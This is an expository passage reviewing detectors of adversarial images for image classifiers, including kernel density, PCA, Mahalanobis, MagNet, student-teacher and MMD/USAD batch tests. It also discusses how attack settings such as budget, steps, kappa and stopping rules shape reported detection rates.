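Each training image adds a value between 0 and 1 that shrinks with distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast it shrinks. With $\sigma = 1$ and three training images at distances 0.5, 1 and 1, the density is 0.50. At distances 2, 2 and 3, it is 0.012. The detector flags an image if its density is below a threshold.

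The detector caught CW examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner compared each CIFAR-10 test image with the closest adversarial example CW found for it. In 80% of cases the adversarial example had the higher density, meaning it looked more typical of the wrong class than the original did of the right one. A detector that flags low densities will therefore tend to flag the clean image before the adversarial one.

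This seems to conflict with the 93.8% AUC that KD+BU, which combines kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty, reached on CW examples from CIFAR-10. But Bayesian uncertainty alone detected 95% of CW examples on that dataset. KD+BU is also trained on attacks, so unlike a clean-only detector, it could learn to treat high density as a sign of an attack.

Carlini and Wagner ran an adaptive attack on MNIST, where the density did work. They added a second penalty to the CW loss,

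$$\ell_2(x') = \max(-\log \mathrm{KD}(x') - \epsilon,\; 0),$$

and set $\epsilon$ (here a cut-off, not a perturbation budget) to the median of $-\log \mathrm{KD}$ over the training images. The penalty disappears once the attacked image has a higher density than half of the training set. They first ran ordinary CW, then started from its result and lowered the density penalty. The attack evaded the detector, but the average $L_2$ change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it.

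The attack doesn't need the defender's data. When Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker only the other 5%, the attack worked with the same amount of distortion. They suggest the density helps on MNIST because it acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had found similar classifiers hard to fool on those digits. They give no FGSM or PGD results for the density.

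### Principal components and the border of MNIST

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which clean images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial images have unusually large values along the last of these directions, where clean images hardly vary.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST with CW examples. They averaged the absolute value of each component over many images and found no difference between clean and attacked images on the first components but a large one on the last. The blank border around each digit caused this difference. Border pixels are zero in nearly every clean image, so the last components consist almost entirely of border pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. CW usually makes some border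 pixels slightly brighter than zero, which is far more than those pixels normally vary.

An attacker might avoid detection by leaving an image's blank border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the clean and adversarial versions.

A defence by Bhagoji and colleagues makes it possible to test how much harder an attack becomes when it must avoid the late components, because the classifier uses only the first $K$ components and ignores any change to the rest. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such networks with different values of $K$. The hardest to fool used the first 25 components, and fooling it took almost three times as much distortion as fooling the network that used all 784. Even so, it was easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network with no defence. When they instead gave a convolutional network images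 rebuilt from the first components, the restriction gave no protection.

Carlini and Wagner also found that an adaptive attack can defeat Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, even on MNIST, by changing only the early principal components. Applying PCA to hidden layers did no better. Li and Li's detector does this and also trains on attacked images, but its first stage caught only 56% of CW examples on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 40%.

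### Mahalanobis distance on clean data alone

In terms of principal components, the Mahalanobis distance that Lee and colleagues use is a simple sum. If $a_j$ is the deviation of the image's activations from a class mean along the $j$th component, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of clean activations along it, the squared distance is

$$d^2 = \sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Suppose the clean data has a variance of 4 along the first component and 0.25 along the second. A deviation of 2 then gives a variance-scaled squared distance of 1 along the first component and 16 along the second.

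Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, replaced the detector's attack-trained layer weights with a one-class support vector machine trained only on clean images. They did the same for LID, in one of the few tests of LID trained without attack data. The table gives the AUC in per cent for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The last two rows show their own detector, which compares random projections of the activations.

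| Detector and number of clean images | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, about 400 | 50.2 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Mahalanobis, about 4,000 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| LID, about 400 | 57.0 | 52.5 | 54.0 |
| LID, about 4,000 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| Random subspaces, about 400 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 95.4 |
| Random subspaces, about 4,000 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.7 |

With 400 clean images, the Mahalanobis detector is close to chance, probably because 400 images are too few to estimate the covariance matrix. The last hidden layer has 512 features, so 400 images leave some directions with an estimated variance of zero, and the detector's formula divides by the variance. On another network, DenseNet-161, the detector's AUC was 50.0% for every attack on both datasets, which suggests that it gave every image the same score.

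With ten times as many clean images, the AUC rises to between 83% and 86%. This is a fairer estimate of how well the Mahalanobis distance works without attacked images, though a defender would normally have the whole training set and might do better. Drenkow and colleagues did not test the method against an adaptive attack.

LID stays near chance even with the larger set, probably because the one-class model has no way to exclude the uninformative layers. A threshold on the single best layer could do better.

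### Agreement across random subspaces

The detector by Drenkow and colleagues compares an image with class prototypes, which are the average activations of each class in the last hidden layer. It multiplies the image's 512 activations by a random matrix to get 16 numbers, does the same to each prototype, and finds the nearest prototype. It does this with eight random matrices and flags the image if too few of the results agree. If the image is nearest to "dog" in six projections and "cat" in two, the agreement is 0.75, and the detector would flag it at a threshold of 0.8.

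They base the method on the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances if they keep enough dimensions. In the form they quote, projecting $k$ points to $m$ dimensions can keep all squared distances within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ if

$$m \geq \frac{8 \ln k}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For ten prototypes and one test image, 16 dimensions give an $\epsilon$ of about 1.1, so the lemma gives no guarantee. Drenkow and colleagues point out that projection usually preserves distances with fewer dimensions than the lemma requires.

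The detector depends on the projections being imprecise. Projecting to 16 dimensions typically makes a squared distance about a third larger or smaller than its average across projections. This can change which prototype is nearest if the image is about equally far from two of them, but hardly ever does if one is much closer. The score therefore mostly measures whether the image lies between classes. Consistent with this explanation, the AUC for CW falls from 95.4% to 87.3% when the projections keep 128 dimensions and so preserve distances better.

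On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the AUC for detecting untargeted FGSM, PGD and CW attacks was at least 92.6% on each of three networks. It was much lower on mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at 79.0% for FGSM and 76.0% for both PGD and CW.

Targeted attacks were also harder to detect. Against targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the AUC was 85.8% for PGD, 87.8% for CW and 51.7% for FGSM, which is barely better than chance. Feature squeezing, by contrast, did worst on untargeted attacks. Drenkow and colleagues don't explain the FGSM result. The AUC range of 92% to 98% in their abstract leaves out the targeted attacks and mini-ImageNet.

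They report no adaptive attack. A small change to the image usually leaves all eight votes the same, so the agreement score has no useful gradient, which they count as an advantage. But an attacker could ignore the votes and push the full activation towards the wrong class's prototype until it is much closer to that prototype than to any other. The projections would then nearly all agree. CW with a high confidence setting might have this effect even if the attacker didn't know about the detector.

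### MagNet: rebuilding the image

MagNet, by Meng and Chen, reconstructs images with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a restricted representation. The score for an image $x$ is its reconstruction error, for example $\|x - A(x)\|$, where $A$ is the autoencoder. MagNet assumes that an autoencoder trained only on clean images won't reproduce an adversarial change.

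How well this works depends on how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds clean images. Suppose its typical error is 0.01 per pixel on a handwritten digit, and an attack adds a change of 8/255, or 0.031, that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. If the two errors are unrelated, the typical error more than triples, to about 0.033. On a colour photograph with fine texture, the clean error might be 0.05, and the same attack would raise it only to 0.059.

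This fits Xu and colleagues' comparison of MagNet with feature squeezing, in which MagNet did far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues combined the results for all the attacks, without giving separate rates for FGSM and CW, and didn't test PGD.

Meng and Chen considered an attacker who knows about the detector. According to Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, the defender trains many copies of it from different random starting points and uses one, and the attacker doesn't know which. An adversarial example that fools several copies at once may well fool the one in use, so hiding the choice may not add much protection.

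### Rebuilding the layers of the network

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, apply reconstruction to the classifier's own layers. They assume that an attack mostly disrupts a few layers and leaves the other steps through the network nearly normal. They train small networks on clean images to predict each earlier layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. An attack that disrupts the activations between two layers should make the earlier layer's activations harder to predict.

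If $e_k$ is the squared error at layer $k$, and there are $n$ such layers, the score is roughly

$$\mathrm{RT}(x) = \left(\log n - H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\right) \cdot \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\right).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the errors are equal and falls as one of them dominates. Errors of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1 and 4, with the same average, give about 0.51. This fits the assumption that an attack concentrates its effect. However, if the average error is below 1, the second logarithm is negative and a more concentrated error lowers the score.

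This test can't check the final step from the last hidden layer to the logits, so Yun and colleagues add a second one. They use clean data to tune up to six image transformations so that each changes the activations as much as possible but barely changes the prediction. On an attacked image, the prediction should change a lot compared with the activations, because the attack has moved the image to a point where the prediction is less stable. They multiply the ratio between the two changes by the entropy of the original prediction, then take the logarithm.

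That multiplication could make confident attacks harder to detect. In a two-class network, a prediction of 99.995% has an entropy about 1,300 times smaller than a prediction of 50%, which lowers the score by about 7. A CW example with a high kappa could therefore score about the same as a confidently classified clean image, unless the change in the prediction offsets the low entropy.

To combine the two scores, Yun and colleagues convert each one's percentile among clean images to the corresponding value on a standard normal distribution, then add the squares of the two values. A score at either the 2.5th or the 97.5th percentile adds 3.84 (1.96 squared) to the total, so the detector flags unusually low scores as well as high ones. If the two scores were independent on clean images, a threshold of 5.99 would flag 5% of those images.

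Yun and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, under both static and adaptive attacks. They fit the whole method on unlabelled clean images, and it needs no second large network. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* describes a related detector that works in the opposite direction, predicting the deeper layers from the early ones and using the prediction error as its score.

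### Students that imitate the classifier

Rojas adapted a method that factories use to find defective products. It trains ten small "student" networks to reproduce the activations of a "teacher" on clean images. The teacher is the ResNet-18 that the attacker is trying to fool. An attack changes the teacher's activations, and the students should fail to reproduce those changes because they were trained only on clean images.

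The score combines how far the students are from the teacher with how far they are from one another:

$$e = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\|S_n(x) - T(x)\|_2^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\|S_n(x) - \bar S(x)\|_2^2.$$

$T$ is the teacher, $S_n$ is one of the $M$ students, and $\bar S$ is the students' average. Suppose the teacher outputs 3.0 on an attacked image and two students output 1.2 and 1.8. The imitation error $e$ is then 2.34 and the disagreement $v$ is 0.09. Rojas puts both on a common scale using their means and standard deviations on clean images, adds them, and averages the sum over the image.

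The detector is nearly clean-only. Its students train on clean images, but Rojas used FGSM images to choose which version of their weights to keep. The thesis describes this step as useful but not necessary.

Rojas compared it with three other detectors, including a version of the Mahalanobis detector fitted on FGSM images. Another was a detector by Wang, Miller and Kesidis, built on a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network makes artificial images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Here the second network also learns to classify both kinds of image. If it considers an image real with probability $D(x)$ and gives the classifier's label $y$ a probability of $P(y \mid x)$, the score is

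$$\log D(x) + \log P(y \mid x).$$

The detector flags images with low scores. An image scores low if it looks artificial or if the second network gives its label a low probability. An image rated 80% real whose label gets only 2% from the second network scores −4.1, while an image rated 90% real whose label gets 95% scores −0.16. The detector is trained without adversarial examples.

The main measure in the thesis is the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range, which would be 10% for a detector that flags images at random. The table gives this average as a percentage, calculated over all attacked images, including those that failed to fool the classifier.

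| Dataset and attack ($L_\infty$) | Students | GAN | Mahalanobis, fitted on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, FGSM, 8/255 | 97 | 40 | 61 |
| SVHN, PGD, 8/255 | 92 | 68 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 8/255 | 58 | 32 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 4/255 | 23 | 77 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 8/255 | 44 | 78 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 16/255 | 84 | 70 | 99 |
| ImageNet, FGSM, 8/255 | 20 | not tested | 55 |
| ImageNet, PGD, 8/255 | 12 | not tested | 77 |

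The students do very well on house numbers but are barely better than chance against PGD on ImageNet. Rojas suggests that the students have to learn how images turn into activations, which gets harder as the images become more varied, while the Mahalanobis detector only has to describe the activations. Larger students might narrow the gap, but Rojas didn't have the computing power to try them.

The GAN detector is the best of the three on CIFAR-10 at the smallest PGD budget, even though it uses no information about attacks. Its detection rate falls at larger budgets, where the second network also begins to get the images wrong and so provides less useful evidence about the label. It does worse on FGSM than on PGD, perhaps because many FGSM images at this budget still get the correct label, which leaves no error for the second network to reveal.

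Rojas didn't test CW, but the results for small $L_2$ budgets suggest that the students would probably miss most of the smallest changes CW finds. On CIFAR-10, PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8%, and the students' average detection rate was 20%. CW's smallest changes on undefended CIFAR-10 networks have an average $L_2$ length of only about 0.2.

The thesis also tests an adaptive version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's score. Rojas tried twelve ways of balancing the two aims, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 10%. On SVHN, the attack fooled both the classifier and the student detector about 20% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the other three detectors. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it had a very high success rate against every detector tested.

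On MNIST the attack failed against all four detectors. This is weak evidence that they are robust, because the budget was hardly large enough to fool the classifier even without a detector. Ordinary PGD left the classifier 96% accurate at a budget of 0.063 and 22% accurate at 0.125. According to the thesis abstract, the student detector was the only one to remain robust on two of the four datasets, but the results support this only for SVHN. The SVHN attack used 20 steps and no random restarts, so a longer search might succeed more often.

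### Maximum mean discrepancy

A defender who can wait for several inputs can test them together. An effect too weak to identify one attacked image may be detectable in the average of many.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a batch of clean images with a batch of incoming ones. It uses a kernel $\kappa$, a measure of similarity that is typically near 1 for inputs that are alike and near 0 for inputs that aren't. If $x$ and $x'$ are clean inputs and $y$ and $y'$ come from the new batch, then

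$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)].$$

If inputs are as similar across the batches as within them, the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each batch and 0.4 between them, the result is 0.4.

The defender sets the threshold by pooling the two batches, splitting them at random many times, and computing the discrepancy for each split. The test rejects the batch if the original discrepancy is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. A clean batch from the same source as the reference images then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

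Grosse and colleagues proposed a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to detect adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner tried it on targeted CW examples, using the same fast approximation of the MMD because the exact version is too slow to compute. They found no significant difference between clean and adversarial images in sets of 100 on MNIST, or on CIFAR-10 with sets as large as 10,000, the whole test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

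### USAD: comparing spread and stability

Later researchers made two such changes. SAMMD, a recent version of the test, compares the classifier's activations instead of the images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, also changed the quantity being compared, because the MMD responds mainly to a shift in the average. They found that clean and attacked batches could have similar MMD values even when the attacked activations were clearly more spread out.

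Their first statistic, the variance discrepancy (VD), compares the spread of a new batch with that of a clean batch. The spread of a batch is the average similarity of an input to itself minus the average similarity between different inputs, computed from the activations of the last hidden layer. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity of an input to itself is 1. If the average similarity between different inputs is 0.8 in the clean batch and 0.5 in the new one, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.5, and the VD is the squared difference, 0.09. Because the difference is squared, the VD rises whether the new batch is unusually tight or unusually spread out.

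The second statistic, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), compares how stable the activations of two batches are under random noise. Zhou and colleagues add noise to each image several times and compute one covariance matrix per image from the resulting activations. They then use the MMD formula to compare the two batches' matrices. They expect attacked images to react differently to noise because such images tend to lie near decision boundaries.

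USAD, short for Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, combines the two statistics into

$$\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD} & \mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD}\\ \mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance of the two statistics when both batches are clean. As in the Mahalanobis distance, a statistic that hardly varies on clean data gets more weight. The threshold again comes from shuffling.

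Zhou and colleagues report power, the share of attacked batches that the test rejects with an allowed false-alarm rate of 5% on clean batches. The table gives power in per cent on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, for batches in which every image is adversarial. MMD-DUAL is an MMD test that combines several kernels.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
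| SAMMD | 29.2 | 48.6 | 83.2 |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2 | 97.8 | 100 |
| PCD alone | 48.6 | 82.8 | 100 |
| VD alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| USAD | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PCD alone, adaptive attack | 38.8 | 71.4 | 91.4 |
| VD alone, adaptive attack | 18.6 | 32.6 | 61.4 |
| USAD, adaptive attack | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100 |

With batches of 50, USAD also caught essentially all FGSM and CW batches at budgets of 4/255 and above. The CW attack here worked within a fixed budget, whereas Carlini and Wagner used the version that searches for the smallest change, so this doesn't show that USAD would succeed where the MMD failed. Changes barely large enough to fool the classifier may affect the spread of the activations much less.

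In the adaptive tests, PGD raised the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's statistic. With ten images, the detection rate of variance discrepancy fell from 100% to 18.6%, so an attacker can control the spread of the activations quite easily. USAD kept a power of 0.818. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its second statistic, because making an image react normally to noise makes it harder to keep the wrong label.

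That may be right, but the combination held up much better than either part, which is surprising. The attack on USAD has to lower both statistics at once, and it may have got stuck, as the adaptive attack on LID did. Two possible checks are to run USAD on the images that evaded each statistic separately and to give the attacker more steps.

### When most of the batch is clean

An attacker can mix clean images in with adversarial ones. Zhou and colleagues reran the tests on mixed batches of 50 images, using ordinary PGD at 4/255. The table gives the percentage of batches rejected. The last column is the false alarm rate, since all 50 images in those batches are clean.

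| Share of clean images | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 82.8 | 62.0 | 34.4 | 19.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| VD alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 77.8 | 6.0 |
| USAD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 35.0 | 3.8 |

USAD detects ten adversarial images every time when they arrive on their own, but only 35% of the time when they are mixed with 40 clean ones. Variance discrepancy detects mixed batches 77.8% of the time, but it was weaker than USAD under the adaptive attack. An attacker who mixed in clean images and also adapted to the detector would presumably succeed more often than in either table.

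A batch test probably flags a batch with one adversarial image in 50 about as often as it flags a clean batch. Larger batches help only if the number of adversarial images grows too. Batch tests are therefore better suited to detecting an attacker who has to send many adversarial inputs in a short time than one who needs a single misclassification.

Even a correct alarm doesn't show which images are adversarial. If 20 of the 50 are, the operator knows only that the batch differs from the reference set, and has to reject all 50 or check each one by other means. Zhou and colleagues suggest using an alarm to trigger other defences or human inspection. The test can't check images one at a time, because both statistics compare pairs of inputs within the new batch.

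The false alarm rate also applies to batches. At a 5% rate, a defender who tests 10,000 clean inputs in batches of 50 can expect about ten false alarms. Those ten alarms would flag 500 clean inputs, as many as a single-image detector with the same false alarm rate.

An alarm does not prove that there was an attack. The test checks whether the new inputs come from the same distribution as the reference images, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can also trigger it. For example, a new camera, a change in the weather or an unusual run of pictures of one class could alter the spread of the activations.

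## What do the attack settings say about how hard the test was?

Two papers that report detection rates for PGD or CW may have tested their detectors on very different images, because an attack's name doesn't specify most of its settings. FGSM has only one setting, the perturbation budget. PGD also needs a number of steps, a step size, a starting point and a stopping rule. CW needs a confidence level (kappa), a number of iterations and a way of choosing the constant $c$. These settings affect whether the attack fools the classifier, how far the image moves, and how far inside the wrong class it ends up.

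### Distance moved and depth in the wrong class

Some detectors, such as the Mahalanobis detector, measure how far an image lies from clean ones. Others, such as feature squeezing, alter the image and check whether the prediction changes. This second kind works best on adversarial images close to the decision boundary, where a small change can restore the correct label.

The two-pixel classifier $f(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 - 3$ shows how the settings affect each kind of detector. The clean image is a cat with $f = 0.5$, and a negative $f$ means "dog". Suppose a sensitivity test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each pixel. The resulting change in $f$ has a standard deviation of $0.02 \times \sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 0.1$.

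| Image | $L_2$ change | $f$ | Chance that noise changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.50 | under one in a million |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.1 | 0.141 | −0.20 | 2.3% |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.2 | 0.283 | −0.90 | under one in a million |
| CW, kappa 0 | 0.102 | −0.01 | 46% |
| CW, kappa 0.5 | 0.200 | −0.50 | under one in a million |

At a kappa of 0, CW searches for the smallest change that flips the label, so the image ends up just past the decision boundary. Adding noise restores the "cat" label almost half the time, so a sensitivity test can easily catch the attack. At a kappa of 0.5, the attacked image is exactly as stable as the clean one, so the same test can't tell them apart. But the image has moved about twice as far as it did at a kappa of 0, which should help a detector that measures distance.

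Carlini and Wagner saw a similar effect on a real network. They blurred CW images by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 window, apparently on MNIST. At low confidence, 80% of the images were no longer misclassified after blurring. The changes had to be three times as large for the images to stay misclassified after blurring.

### Budget

A larger perturbation budget can make an attack easier or harder to detect, depending on the detector. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, feature squeezing detected 8.2% at a budget of 8/255 and 0.2% at 16/255, while Rojas's student networks detected 23% at 4/255 and 84% at 16/255. Zhou and colleagues tested the batch detector USAD at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and it also did better at the larger ones.

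A budget is an upper limit, so an attacker who may change each pixel by 16 levels can also change it by four. If a detector does better at large budgets, its detection rate at the largest one overstates the protection. For example, if attacks with a small budget fool the classifier on 60% of images and the detector catches 25% of those, 45% of the images fool the classifier undetected. If attacks with a larger budget fool the classifier every time but the detector catches 80% of them, only 20% go undetected, so the attacker does better with the smaller budget.

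The budget matters most for FGSM, which has no other setting to make up for a poor choice. If the budget is too small, the classifier still labels many images correctly, and if it is too large, FGSM changes every image more than necessary. PGD can use extra steps to find a better direction within the same budget.

### Steps, step size and random starts

PGD can move a pixel from its starting point by at most the number of steps times the step size. Ten steps of 0.5/255 move it at most 5/255, so a run that starts at the original image can never use a full budget of 8/255. *GraphRectify* uses 20 steps of 2/255, which total 40/255, or five times that budget.

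An attack that takes too few steps usually leaves the image less far inside the wrong class, which makes it easier for a sensitivity test to detect. Some images need many more steps than others. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) defines hard-to-attack images as those the network still classifies correctly after 2,000 attack iterations. It argues that giving every image the same number of steps is unreasonable, and that most attacks make a network look more robust than it is, even with many iterations.

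With random restarts, the attacker runs PGD from several starting points and keeps the best result. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against networks trained to resist attacks, because restarts explore more of the space around the image.

More steps can't always replace restarts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) gives results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered its accuracy under attack only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts, its accuracy was 52.9%. This last figure is from 1,000 test images, so its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, though sampling error probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

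Restarts should matter less for most of the tests of clean-only detectors, because ordinary networks are easy to fool in one run. They could still change the detection rate, since different starting points lead to different attacked images.

### The settings reported for GradID

GradID, which estimates the dimensionality of gradients, reached detection rates of 96.4% for FGSM and 100% for PGD on CIFAR-10. Razmjoo and colleagues list the settings for their tests on CIFAR-10 and MS COCO. The table converts these settings to the 0-to-255 scale, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, and compares each budget with the common budget of 8/255.

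| Attack | Budget | Budget in levels | Share of 8/255 | Step in levels | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.008 | 2.0 | 26% | – | 1 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 2.6 | 32% | 5.1 | 40 |
| BIM | 0.03 | 7.7 | 96% | 2.6 | 10 |

The PGD step size is 0.02, twice the budget. PGD may move a pixel with an original value of 0.500 anywhere between 0.490 and 0.510. If the pixel is now at 0.497, a step takes it to 0.517 when the gradient is positive or 0.477 when it is negative, and clipping then brings it back to 0.510 or 0.490, respectively.

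The same thing happens wherever the pixel is within its range. The range is at most $2\epsilon$ wide, so a step of $2\epsilon$ always reaches or passes an edge. For every pixel with a nonzero gradient, the PGD update becomes

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\right).$$

Each iteration is therefore an FGSM step from the original image $x$, except that the gradient comes from the previous attacked image $x_k$. In 40 steps, the attack can try up to 40 combinations of pixels at the edges of their ranges, but it can't make finer adjustments. The random start affects the result only through the first gradient, except at pixels whose gradient is zero. A pixel jumps across its whole range when its gradient changes sign, so the last image may not be the best one the run found.

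The attack could still have succeeded. If the loss is close to linear over such a small range, the most damaging change puts every pixel at an edge, and a single step would find it. Xu and colleagues ran BIM on CIFAR-10 with an even smaller budget, 0.008, and reduced their network's accuracy to 8%. The step size may also be a misprint, since 0.002, a fifth of the budget, would be quite ordinary. If the reported value is right, though, the attack searched less thoroughly than 40 steps normally would.

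The small budgets may matter more than the step size. Razmjoo and colleagues expect GradID to work because an attack pushes an image just across the decision boundary, where the loss surface is steep. A budget of two or three levels leaves the attack less room to push the image further past the boundary. The BIM results only partly ease this concern. BIM used nearly the full 8/255, and GradID detected 98.4% of its images on CIFAR-10 but 86.2% on COCO, compared with 95.3% of PGD images on COCO.

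Razmjoo and colleagues don't report how often the attacks fooled the classifier, which is a particular problem for FGSM. In tests by Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, a CIFAR-10 network still labelled 62.7% of FGSM images correctly at a budget of 0.02, more than twice the budget used to test GradID. If FGSM failed about as often against GradID's network, and the 96.4% detection rate includes those failures, then GradID must have flagged many images that the network labelled correctly. Misclassification alone then couldn't explain the detection rate, even if the detector had access to the true labels.

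Razmjoo and colleagues used more common PGD settings for SVHN, with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. GradID's overall accuracy on SVHN was 85.4%.

### When the attack stops

An iterative attack can stop as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong or continue for a fixed number of steps. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman et al., 2017) compared these two versions of BIM, and Ma and colleagues later used both to test LID. The table shows Ma and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where KD is kernel density and BU is Bayesian uncertainty.

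| Measure | Stopped at first misclassification | Fixed 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Average $L_2$ change | 0.48 | 3.39 |
| AUC, LID | 82.5% | 99.8% |
| AUC, KD | 68.4% | 98.7% |
| AUC, BU | 81.6% | 97.3% |
| AUC, LID trained on FGSM | 82.3% | 91.6% |
| AUC, BU trained on FGSM | 81.7% | 2.65% |

Both versions fooled the classifier every time, so success rates alone wouldn't show that they produce different images. Stopping early doesn't weaken a test of classifier accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the label, but the stopping rule can change a detector's AUC from mediocre to nearly perfect.

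In the last row, the extra steps have the opposite effect, because the detector learned from FGSM to flag high uncertainty and the 50-step images have low uncertainty. A clean-only detector built on the assumption that attacks raise uncertainty would also miss these images.

Feinman and colleagues' data also support this. On CIFAR-10, 83.4% of BIM images had higher model uncertainty than their originals when the attack stopped at the decision boundary, compared with 4.0% when it continued well past it.

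Running an attack longer doesn't always make it easier to detect. When Feinman and colleagues combined kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty, the longer attack raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 81.1% to 95.4% but lowered it on MNIST from 97.2% to 82.1%.

The LID results also depend on how large the changes were. An average $L_2$ change of 3.39, spread over 3,072 pixel values, requires a budget of at least 0.061, or about 16/255, which is twice the usual budget today.

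This may help explain why high-confidence images evaded LID in Athalye and colleagues' test. Their budget of 0.015 limited the $L_2$ change to 0.83, about a quarter of the average for the 50-step BIM images. The classifier probably also misclassified those BIM images with high confidence, but they differed much more from the originals. The hardest images for LID to detect may be those that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence after only a small change.

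### Kappa, $c$ and iterations

The CW attack on GradID used a kappa of 2, which is low compared with other tests. In a two-class network, a kappa of 0 gives the wrong class a probability of 50%, a kappa of 2 gives it 88%, and a kappa of 10 gives it 99.995%. LID's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.1% at a kappa of 0 to 83.2% at a kappa of 20. An untargeted attack with a kappa of 30 got past feature squeezing on 78% of images.

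The same kappa can mean different things on different networks, because its effect depends on the scale of the logits. If every logit of the two-pixel classifier were ten times as large, it would label every image as before, but a kappa of 0.5 would require $f$ to fall only to −0.05 on the original scale, and the $L_2$ change would shrink from 0.20 to 0.11. Tests are easier to compare when they also report the average change or the classifier's final confidence.

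A fixed value of $c$ can also weaken the attack. In the two-pixel example with a $c$ of 0.1 and a kappa of 2, the best solution has $f = -0.75$, so the label flips but the wrong class leads by only 0.75 instead of 2. Any $c$ of at least 0.2 gives the full lead. On a real network, using one value for every image can make the attack fail on difficult images, fall short of the stated confidence, or change easy images more than necessary.

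Binary search reduces these problems, but Razmjoo and colleagues list a single value, 2, which suggests they didn't search. They ran 500 iterations, whereas Carlini and Wagner's experiments with different losses in 2016 used up to 200,000, though ordinary networks may need far fewer. A short run is more likely to leave the changes larger than necessary, which could make the attack easier for some detectors to catch.

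The version of CW also matters. Three papers use the same name for the attack, but the average $L_2$ change on CIFAR-10 was 2.70 (Feinman and colleagues), 0.37 (Ma and colleagues) and 0.17 (Carlini and Wagner). Feinman and colleagues used the $L_0$ version, which changes fewer pixels by larger amounts. The networks also differed.

### How weak attacks flatter a detector

Results for a detector by Metzen and colleagues depended heavily on the choice of attack. The detector is a small neural network that reads activations from inside the classifier. It learns from both clean and attacked images, so it isn't clean-only. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it for CIFAR-10 and confirmed that it caught 99% of images attacked with FGSM or JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. Against CW, the best version they could train caught 81% of attacked images but also flagged 28% of clean ones. They concluded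 that testing against weak attacks gives a biased view of a defence.

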